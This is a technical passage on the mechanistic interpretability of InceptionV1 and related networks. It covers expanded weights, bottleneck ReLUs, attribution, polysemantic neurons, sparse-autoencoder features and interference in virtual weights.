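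Multiplying weights across more layers produces smooth maps that *Visualizing Weights* compares to pictures of electron orbitals. The published example runs from conv2d1 to mixed3b 268. Voss and colleagues say it is typical rather than hand-picked, but they do not know how to interpret it. Some of the smoothness may come from the multiplication itself. Convolving two rows of weights (1, 1, 1) gives (1, 2, 3, 2, 1), and convolving that with a third gives (1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1), a smooth hump. One could test this by shuffling which channels connect to which, keeping each kernel map intact, and seeing whether the smooth shapes remain.

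In *clip enrichment circuits*, Hough, Liu and Ryan used expanded weights over longer distances to study the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They found that the earlier a neuron was in the network, the less often its weights to the last convolutional layer were near zero. Positive and negative weights were roughly balanced. They took this to mean that early features are more versatile. Expanded weights over longer distances also sum more routes, which could make values near zero rarer regardless of what the neurons detect. But in the few cases they examined, the pattern appeared only for the last convolutional layer, and a general effect of multiplying weights should have appeared elsewhere too. If both signs are also common among the individual routes, routes could be cancelling each other in many of these long-distance weights.

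### The ReLU inside a bottleneck

Most drawings of a single step from mixed3a to mixed3b also skip the ReLU in the bottleneck. Szegedy and colleagues regarded it as an advantage that the 1×1 reductions were "dual-purpose", saving computation and adding a nonlinearity. The drawn product assumes that every bottleneck channel is above zero at every position in the window. On a real photograph, the map for the 5×5 branch is

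Σ g(b, x, y) · U[i, b] · V[x, y, b, j]

where the sum runs over the 32 bottleneck channels b, and g is 1 where the channel is above zero and 0 elsewhere. With 25 positions, 800 of these switches affect the later neuron's input at one place. The actual map can therefore have weak or missing cells where the drawn one has strong weights, and the gaps change from one photograph to the next.

The error is small if the channels that carry most of the connection are above zero whenever the earlier neuron fires. It is larger if the routes have mixed signs, as in the boundary detector, or if a bottleneck channel fires only when several inputs are active at once. Suppose a channel computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 3) and excites the later neuron with a weight of 1. The channel stays at zero if either input fires alone at strength 2, but outputs 1 if both do. The expanded weights show two independent excitatory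 connections of strength 1, although the channel behaves more like a logical AND. Kernel maps can't show this because each one covers only one input.

Another response is to change the network so that no ReLU needs ignoring. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) presents bilinear layers as a replacement that still works well. A bilinear layer has no ReLU and instead multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. It could compare textures as follows:

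(L − R) · (L − R) = L² − 2LR + R²

This is also large when the texture changes in either direction, but the weights fix the coefficients 1, −2 and 1, and these don't cancel. It requires training a new network, so it cannot correct a diagram of InceptionV1.

### How often does the earlier neuron fire?

Even an exact weight describes only what happens if the earlier neuron fires. The invented example below shows how much the ranking of a neuron's inputs depends on the measure of importance. Spread is the standard deviation of an input's contribution across positions.

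| Input | Weight | How often it fires | Strength when firing | Average contribution | Spread of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 | 1% of positions | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Frequent | 0.2 | 50% of positions | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant | 0.1 | Everywhere | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The input with the largest weight contributes the least on average, and the one with the smallest weight contributes the most. Which input matters most depends on whether one wants to explain the later neuron's typical activity or its strongest responses. The constant input acts like a bias, raising the later neuron's input by the same amount everywhere, and carries no information about what is in the image. The rare input contributes nothing at 99% of positions but adds 10 when it fires, which could determine whether the later neuron fires too.

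CLIP's image network gives a real example in which the weights cannot rank two inputs. The network is a ResNet, so its blocks add their output to copies of earlier activations that shortcuts carry past them unchanged. Both inputs to this addition have a weight of exactly 1. For channel 295 near the end of the network, the shortcut carries a response to daisies and the block adds a response to monarch butterflies. Hough, Liu and Ryan estimated that the shortcut supplied 98% of the total, and the photographs that most activated the final neuron showed daisies and no butterflies. Their estimate used an image optimized for the final neuron, and such images may be unlike photographs. They had doubts about the method and planned to repeat the estimate with each neuron's 100 most activating photographs.

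### Attribution on one photograph

Attribution combines weights with activations by measuring how much each earlier neuron contributed to a later one on a particular image. For the curve detectors of mixed3b, the circuits team multiplied the two at every offset:

attribution[x, y, i] = W[x, y, i, j] · a(p + (x, y), i)

For a direct convolution, these numbers and the bias add up exactly to the later neuron's input at position p. Summing the numbers over the window gives one total per earlier neuron, and summing them over the earlier neurons gives a map of how much each place in the window contributed.

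Pictures made from attributions can correct the impression left by a misleading set of photographs. For the curve detector mixed3b 379, these pictures showed curves, although many of the images that most activate it are clocks and might suggest that it detects clocks. The team used the absolute values of the attributions, so each picture included features that had inhibited the neuron. A viewer therefore can't tell whether a feature in the picture raised or lowered the neuron's input.

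The team treated the curve detector's input before its ReLU as a linear function of mixed3a. Strictly, this is true only if one ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck. Using the gradient on that photograph in place of W fixes the problem:

attribution[x, y, i] = a(p + (x, y), i) · ∂z(p, j)/∂a(p + (x, y), i)

The gradient includes the actual state of every switch, so the attributions add up to the later neuron's input minus both its own bias and the biases that arrive through open bottleneck channels.

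Attribution takes more work to compute and to read. The weights from mixed3a to one neuron in the 5×5 branch are 6,400 numbers, whereas attribution produces 6,400 numbers for each of the neuron's 784 positions, or about five million per photograph. It also loses an advantage of weights, which *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out for language models: weights describe one unit's direct effect on another in every context. An attribution applies only to one image, so a reader who looks at the wrong images may miss a connection altogether.

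Attribution misses the connections that explain the black-and-white detectors. These detectors fire because the color neurons are silent, but a silent neuron has an activation of zero, so its attribution is zero however large its weight. On a black-and-white photograph, attribution would assign the response to the bias and any small positive inputs, and would omit the color neurons. The large negative weights from the color neurons are more useful here because they explain what the detectors respond to. For the boundary detector, the expanded weights cancel, but attribution shows the connection.

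### Gradients over many photographs

Voss and colleagues named three techniques that could reveal canceled connections and left them for a future article:

- taking the gradient on a particular example;
- factoring the gradients over many examples to find the main cases;
- finding the largest achievable gradient between two neurons, which they call the "best case" for excitation.

A gradient on one photograph handles the small circuit correctly. If L is 3 and R is 1, only A fires, and raising L raises the output. If L is 1 and R is 3, only B fires, and raising L lowers it. Averaging over photographs can bring the cancellation back, depending on what one averages:

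| Quantity for L | L = 3, R = 1 | L = 1, R = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Absolute value of activation × gradient | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The pruning score that Hamblin and colleagues adopted uses the absolute value, so positive and negative values cannot cancel, but the score does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits.

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, applied a version of activation times gradient to InceptionV1. They scored each pair of neurons in successive layers by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the gradient of the later neuron's overall strength, then averaged over images of one concept. Starting from the highest scores, they went back and forth through the layers, keeping the neurons most strongly linked to those already chosen in neighboring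 layers. With 100 photographs of cars and five neurons per layer, the method recovered every neuron in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found from the weights, along with others that also respond to cars. Reading the largest weights had therefore missed some relevant neurons in this circuit.

Weights were less useful in a second experiment. Rajaram and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV1 on images that each combined objects from two ImageNet categories, such as a tabby cat and pajamas. They chose neurons in the last three layers by four methods, blocked the signal between the chosen neurons in the first two of these layers, and measured how well the network still recognized images containing the concept. Blocking had a negligible effect when they chose neurons by weight size or at random, a significant effect when they chose those with the highest activations, and a much larger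 effect when they chose by attribution. Most neurons with the highest activations did not have the highest attributions, so some neurons fire strongly but have little influence on the result.

The comparison somewhat favors attribution and activation, because they were measured on images of the concept, while the size of a weight contains no information about tabby cats. The circuits team started from a neuron they knew detected cars and looked for the neurons that fed into it. Weight size may work well for that task and still be useless for finding a concept's neurons in the first place.

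Averaging over a concept's images also merges different ways of recognizing it. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) raises this as a limitation of the method, which builds a single circuit from the examples. For a boundary detector, an average over many boundaries would show that both kinds of high-low frequency detector contribute, but not that they contribute on different images.

Factoring the gradients should separate such cases. In the small circuit, the gradients with respect to L and R are (1, −1) on one image and (−1, 1) on the other. If each image must have a non-negative share in each factor, two factors are needed to reproduce both gradients, one for each direction. The same constraint split a single contrast in two when applied to the weights of the high-low frequency detectors. In the small circuit, the split is useful because the ReLUs separate the two cases.

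The nearest published method for convolutional networks seems to be *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024). For each neuron in the second-to-last layer of several ResNets, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most and computed activation times gradient for every neuron in the layer before. They then grouped the images by these results using k-means, a form of factorization that puts each image in exactly one group. For one neuron, this separated images of hairy dogs from images of mazes. As measured by CLIP, the image patches within a group were more alike than when the researchers grouped images by the layer's activations. They acknowledge assuming that models like CLIP are a good stand-in for human judgment.

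Their method would have to be changed to explain mixed3b 345 from conv2d2. It uses one number per earlier neuron, the total attribution across positions. In the small circuit, L and R are the same neuron at two positions, so its total is 3 − 1 = 2 when the fine texture is on the left and −1 + 3 = 2 when it is on the right, and the two cases look identical. Telling them apart would require keeping the positions separate or grouping the images by their attributions to mixed3a, where different high-low frequency detectors fire in each case.

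*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradient-based attribution, to trace circuits among individual neurons in language models.

The largest achievable gradient seems to have received less attention. Finding it exactly is hard because some combinations of open and closed ReLUs may not occur for any image. Summing only the positive routes between two neurons gives a simple upper limit, and summing only the negative ones gives a lower limit. For L in the small circuit, the limits are 1 and −1, while the expanded weight is 0. Drawing the two sums as separate maps would distinguish a canceled connection, which has strong weights in both, from an absent one, which is blank in both. The maps would not show which routes can be open at the same time, so a strong map would be a reason to look at gradients on real photographs.

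## What do the maps show when a neuron responds to several unrelated things?

A kernel map between two curve detectors is readable because each neuron has a short description. A polysemantic neuron such as mixed4e 55 is hard to describe briefly because it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rule out that it detects some subtle property all three share, because its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

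They illustrate the problem with a count. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the map between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. Mixed4e 55 has three meanings, so if it fed an invented later neuron that responds to kittens and trucks, there would be six:

| What makes mixed4e 55 fire | Effect on the response to kittens | Effect on the response to trucks |
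|---|---|---|
| Cat face | Useful | Accidental |
| Cat legs | Useful | Accidental |
| Car front | Accidental | Useful |

Any of the three useful connections could explain a positive weight between the two neurons, but the weight also applies to the accidental ones. It multiplies the earlier neuron's activation, whatever made that neuron fire, so all six connections have the same map. The network can still tell cats from cars because each excites a different combination of neurons. A reader can see this only by looking at the weights from all those neurons together.

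A map also can't show whether a neuron is polysemantic or responds to two things for a good reason. The neurons that detect dog heads facing either way have excitatory weights from two separate pathways, and a polysemantic neuron may too. Olah and colleagues call both kinds "multifaceted" in their glossary. A reader can tell only from the labels that left-facing and right-facing heads are related and that a cat's leg and a car are not.

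### A car feature inside dog neurons

In the circuits project, Olah and colleagues traced the connections from a car detector in mixed4c to neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The detector responds only to cars, so one end of each outgoing weight is easy to interpret. At the other end, they found several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, and no pure car detector.

The network had a dedicated car neuron and then mixed its signal with others, which suggests that polysemantic neurons are not simply a failure to separate cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons for more important tasks. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The network can use these extra directions as long as features that share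 neurons rarely occur together.

In a made-up example, neurons A and B in the same layer each detect a different breed of dog, and both also fire for cars. A later car neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1), and a later neuron for A's breed computes ReLU(A − B).

| Image | A | B | Later car neuron | Later first-breed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First breed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second breed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
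| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and first breed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both breeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two neurons represent three features, and the later neurons separate them correctly as long as only one is present. But when a car is beside a dog, the car neuron's response doubles, and two dogs of different breeds activate the two neurons exactly as a car does.

In a weight diagram of this layer, A's picture would probably show a dog, so its weight of 1 to the car neuron would look like a mistake. A's weight of 1 to the first-breed neuron would look normal, although B's weight of −1 only cancels the car signal. The circuits team had the same difficulty with the weights leaving the dog neurons of mixed4d. They could see that the car feature entered these neurons, but not which part of each outgoing weight was for cars and which was for dogs.

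Olah and colleagues hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which other researchers developed mainly on language models, are an attempt at unfolding.

### Sparse autoencoders on the early layers

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the five layers that the circuits project had concentrated on. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations at one image position as a sum of learned directions:

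a(p, i) ≈ b(i) + Σ f(p, k) · D[k, i]

The sum runs over the features k. Here f(p, k) is how strongly feature k is active at position p, which is never negative, and D[k, i] is how much neuron i contributes to that feature's direction. A feature can be spread over many neurons, and one neuron can belong to many features. Training adjusts the directions to minimize

loss = Σ (error)² + λ Σ f(p, k) · |D[k]|

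where |D[k]| is the length of direction k. The second term, known as the L1 penalty, makes it costly to use many features at once, and λ sets how costly. Multiplying by the length stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

The last column below gives the number of features, which is the number of neurons times Gorton's expansion factor.

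| Layer | Neurons covered | λ | Expansion factor | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 768 |

Gorton trained each autoencoder on about 5 billion sets of activations, taken from ten positions per ImageNet photograph. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so she sampled positions with large activations more often. She also corrected a widely used PyTorch version of the network to match the one the circuits team used. It differed slightly in one normalization step, which changed the network's behavior significantly.

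Some of the features explain neurons that researchers had struggled to interpret. For example, Gorton's autoencoder divides conv2d1 44, which the circuits team had been unable to categorize, among features for brightness gradients at various angles, color contrasts and complex edge filters. Another neuron, mixed3b 376, responds to object boundaries, but more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

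The curve detectors were a good test because researchers already knew much about them. Gorton drew curves with many orientations and radii, as the circuits team had done, and measured how the features responded. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations between those of the known neurons, which no single neuron detected.

She also examined mixed3b 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. Three features account for most of its response: one for each orientation and one that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty increased, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the other two rose.

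Gorton calls the work a very early report and supports it with examples instead of a count of interpretable features. To save computation, she trained autoencoders on only one branch of each Inception block, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose window suited it best. Autoencoders later trained on all of mixed3b showed that this assumption was partly wrong, because many features probably spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the branch-only results are probably more complete for curves than for other features.

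### Features without a row

The earlier diagrams had one row or panel per neuron, so a feature without its own neuron could not appear in them. For example, a grid of curve detectors sorted by orientation has no row for an orientation that lacks its own detector. Part of the signal for that orientation may be in the maps of neuron 359, but a diagram of the curve family would leave those maps out or put them in a separate group.

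Ranking connections by size can hide a feature that is spread over many neurons. Suppose ten neurons contribute equally to a feature, and each has a weight of 0.3 to a later neuron. If the feature is a direction of length 1, its entry for each neuron is 1/√10, so its weight to the later neuron is 10 × 1/√10 × 0.3, or about 0.95. A diagram that shows only weights above 0.5 would leave out all ten neurons but include a single neuron with a weight of 0.9, even though that connection is weaker. Some of the long tail of small weights could therefore consist of strong connections spread over many neurons, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

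The published kernel maps still give the correct weights, and the new curve features probably have maps like those between clear curve detectors, but in other orientations. The gap matters more for claims of completeness, such as a claim to explain all of a later neuron's input.

### Weights between learned directions

Drawing the missing rows requires weights between features, which the network doesn't store. The glossary of *Zoom In* already gave a formula for them: multiply the weight tensor by a direction at each end. With D for the directions of the earlier features and E for those of the later ones, the weight is

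V[x, y, k, l] = Σ D[k, i] · W[x, y, i, j] · E[l, j]

where the sum runs over every earlier neuron i and later neuron j. For two layers joined by a 5×5 convolution, this still gives a 5×5 map, which one can color and read like any other. If each direction has a 1 for one neuron and 0 for the rest, the formula gives the ordinary kernel map. Researchers call the results virtual weights.

The multiplication at the earlier end follows from the convolution. Replacing the earlier activations with the autoencoder's sum and collecting the terms that contain feature k gives the map from that feature to neuron j. This map is accurate except for the autoencoder's error and any ReLU in a bottleneck. The multiplication at the later end is less exact because each later neuron applies its own ReLU before the later autoencoder combines the neurons. Most autoencoders use one set of directions to detect features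 and another to rebuild the activations. The detecting set is the natural choice for E because it determines how strongly a later feature responds to its layer's activations.

Bozoukov drew a small circuit of this kind in InceptionV1. His autoencoders covered whole layers, had 16 features per neuron and allowed only 32 features to be active at a position. They used the same directions for detecting and rebuilding, mainly to reduce the number of features that never fire. The drawing covers three layers:

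- mixed4b has one feature for animals facing left and another for animals facing right;
- both lead to a mixed4c feature for animal faces, specifically in animals near the bottom of the image;
- that feature leads to three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs.

The first step resembles the way the dog-head circuit joins two directions, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper describes two ways of finding connections, the formula above and ablation, and doesn't specify which one produced the drawing. Ablation means removing the activations most closely related to a feature and finding the biggest change in the next layer. Those activations usually carry other features too, so one of those may have caused the change. The paper also doesn't examine where in the window each connection excites or inhibits.

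Bozoukov reports that Gorton found another circuit between autoencoder features, from mixed5a to mixed5b. Nobody appears to have redrawn the project's best-known maps, those between mixed3a and mixed3b, with autoencoder features in both layers.

### Why correct features can have misleading weights

Finding the right features would not be enough to make their weights easy to read. In the layer with two dog neurons, the features are known exactly. A car excites A and B equally, and each breed excites one of them. The virtual weights are:

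| Earlier feature | To the later car neuron | To the later first-breed neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| First breed | 1 | 1 |
| Second breed | 1 | −1 |

Both dog breeds have positive weights to the car neuron only because cars share the dogs' neurons, so a reader might mistake dogs for evidence of cars. The car neuron's bias of −1 cancels the input from one breed alone, but when both breeds appear, the neuron fires even without a car.

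In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights. They argue that if two layers hold features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the result as contamination, in which every feature whose direction overlaps with the two being studied contributes to the virtual weight in proportion to the overlap.

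This should affect InceptionV1. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 96 neurons, so at most 96 directions in it can be at right angles, and many of the features in a 768-feature autoencoder must have overlapping directions. But the direct evidence comes from toy models and language models, and nobody seems to have measured interference weights in InceptionV1.

The simplest toy model in the 2025 note compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

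output = ReLU(WᵀW · input + b)

WᵀW is the table of virtual weights. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so the useful connections are easy to identify. When the researchers trained the model twice from different starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. A connection that reappears after retraining is therefore more likely to be useful, although the interference also became more regular with longer training.

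In that model, the useful weights are mostly larger than the rest. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of intended connections, useful and accidental weights overlap in size, so size does not reliably distinguish them. The note reports the same overlap for a language model feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text. It describes all of its results as preliminary and low-confidence.

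The paper discusses two definitions of interference. One compares each virtual weight with its value in an ideal model that has enough room for every feature. The other measures whether removing a weight makes the model worse. Both take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested a learned way of ranking the weights that needs less computation, using a toy model with 128 × 128 virtual weights. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower error than the full model, so the discarded weights had been making the model worse. The other methods in the comparison did poorly at separating these harmful weights from the rest.

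*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the second definition to a trained transformer with one layer. The model's 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights between words or parts of words, positions, learned features and outputs. For the fragment "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output makes "utions" more likely to come next. That never happens in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. But the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were sensible and useful, so a weight's size alone doesn't show whether it helps.

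Removing the 70% of virtual weights that least affected a one-layer language model's output raised its loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.33. But in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped the model on average, so keeping only the helpful weights would still leave far more weights than the original model had parameters. This suggests that autoencoders may not turn InceptionV1 into a small, readable diagram, although a one-layer language model may be a poor guide to an image classifier.

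Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that interference strengthens the signal. That study used autoencoders, some trained on text. Curve detectors with similar orientations often fire for the same curve, so some overlap between their directions may also help. Removing every weight that comes from overlap could therefore remove some of the weights the network uses to detect curves.

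Another approach divides the weights themselves into parts that add up to the originals, with only a few parts active for any given image or text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that one such method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including some with superposition. If the weights really are sums of this kind, this approach would answer the circuits team's question about which part of a weight serves which feature.

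The 2025 note gives an example of a weight that can't be divided between the features it applies to. Two features share a single dimension, one using positive values and the other negative, and both must be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Each feature uses the whole weight, so adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4, which is wrong for both.

### Do the features depend on how the autoencoder was trained?

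Different autoencoders can give different features for the same layer. A larger penalty weakened the double-curve feature in Gorton's experiment, and training on a single branch hid features that cross branches. If the features partly depend on such choices, the maps between them do too.

A specific version of this objection applies to the curve features in the gaps. Suppose two curve detectors prefer angles 60 degrees apart, and a curve halfway between makes both fire at strength 0.6. Representing this with two features of length 1 adds 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 to the penalty, while a single direction that combines the two neurons adds √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. The penalty therefore favors learning a feature for the angle in between, whether or not any later neuron uses that angle separately.

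The penalty might also explain why neuron 359 splits. If the neuron fires with one group of neighbors for the left curve and another for the right, two separate features incur a smaller penalty than a double feature plus corrections. This makes Gorton's test with larger penalties weaker evidence that the network treats the curves separately. The test does show that the rest of the layer distinguishes them, because the autoencoder could not split them this way if the same neighbors fired with both.

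The best reply to this objection is that Gorton tested the features on drawn curves, which were not used in training. If a direction responds to curves at one angle and not at others, the layer contains this information, regardless of how the direction was found. The objection casts more doubt on the number and grouping of the features than on their basic meaning.

Two other kinds of autoencoder show how much the number and grouping of features can vary. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a model on mixed3b to predict the activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of an image from the activations for the original. The model's features formed families, such as curves, lines and corners, that were easier to separate than those of a standard autoencoder. Some of the difference may come from the similarity measure, which ignored rotation and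 mirroring for the new features but not for the standard ones.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the sparsest solution for a regular autoencoder has a separate feature for each orientation of a shape. They designed an autoencoder that uses the same features for every orientation and stores the rotation in a separate matrix. They tested it on small networks trained on artificial images of shapes rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Simple classifiers could often identify the shapes better from its reconstructions than from those of regular autoencoders, but it generally reconstructed activations less accurately when it used few active features.

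The first kind of autoencoder would give a diagram of InceptionV1's curves with one row per orientation, while the second might need only one row and a rule for rotating it. Gorton also mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold, meaning a continuous range of directions instead of a fixed set. If so, there is no correct number of curve detectors, and the ten neurons and the features between them are samples from the same range.
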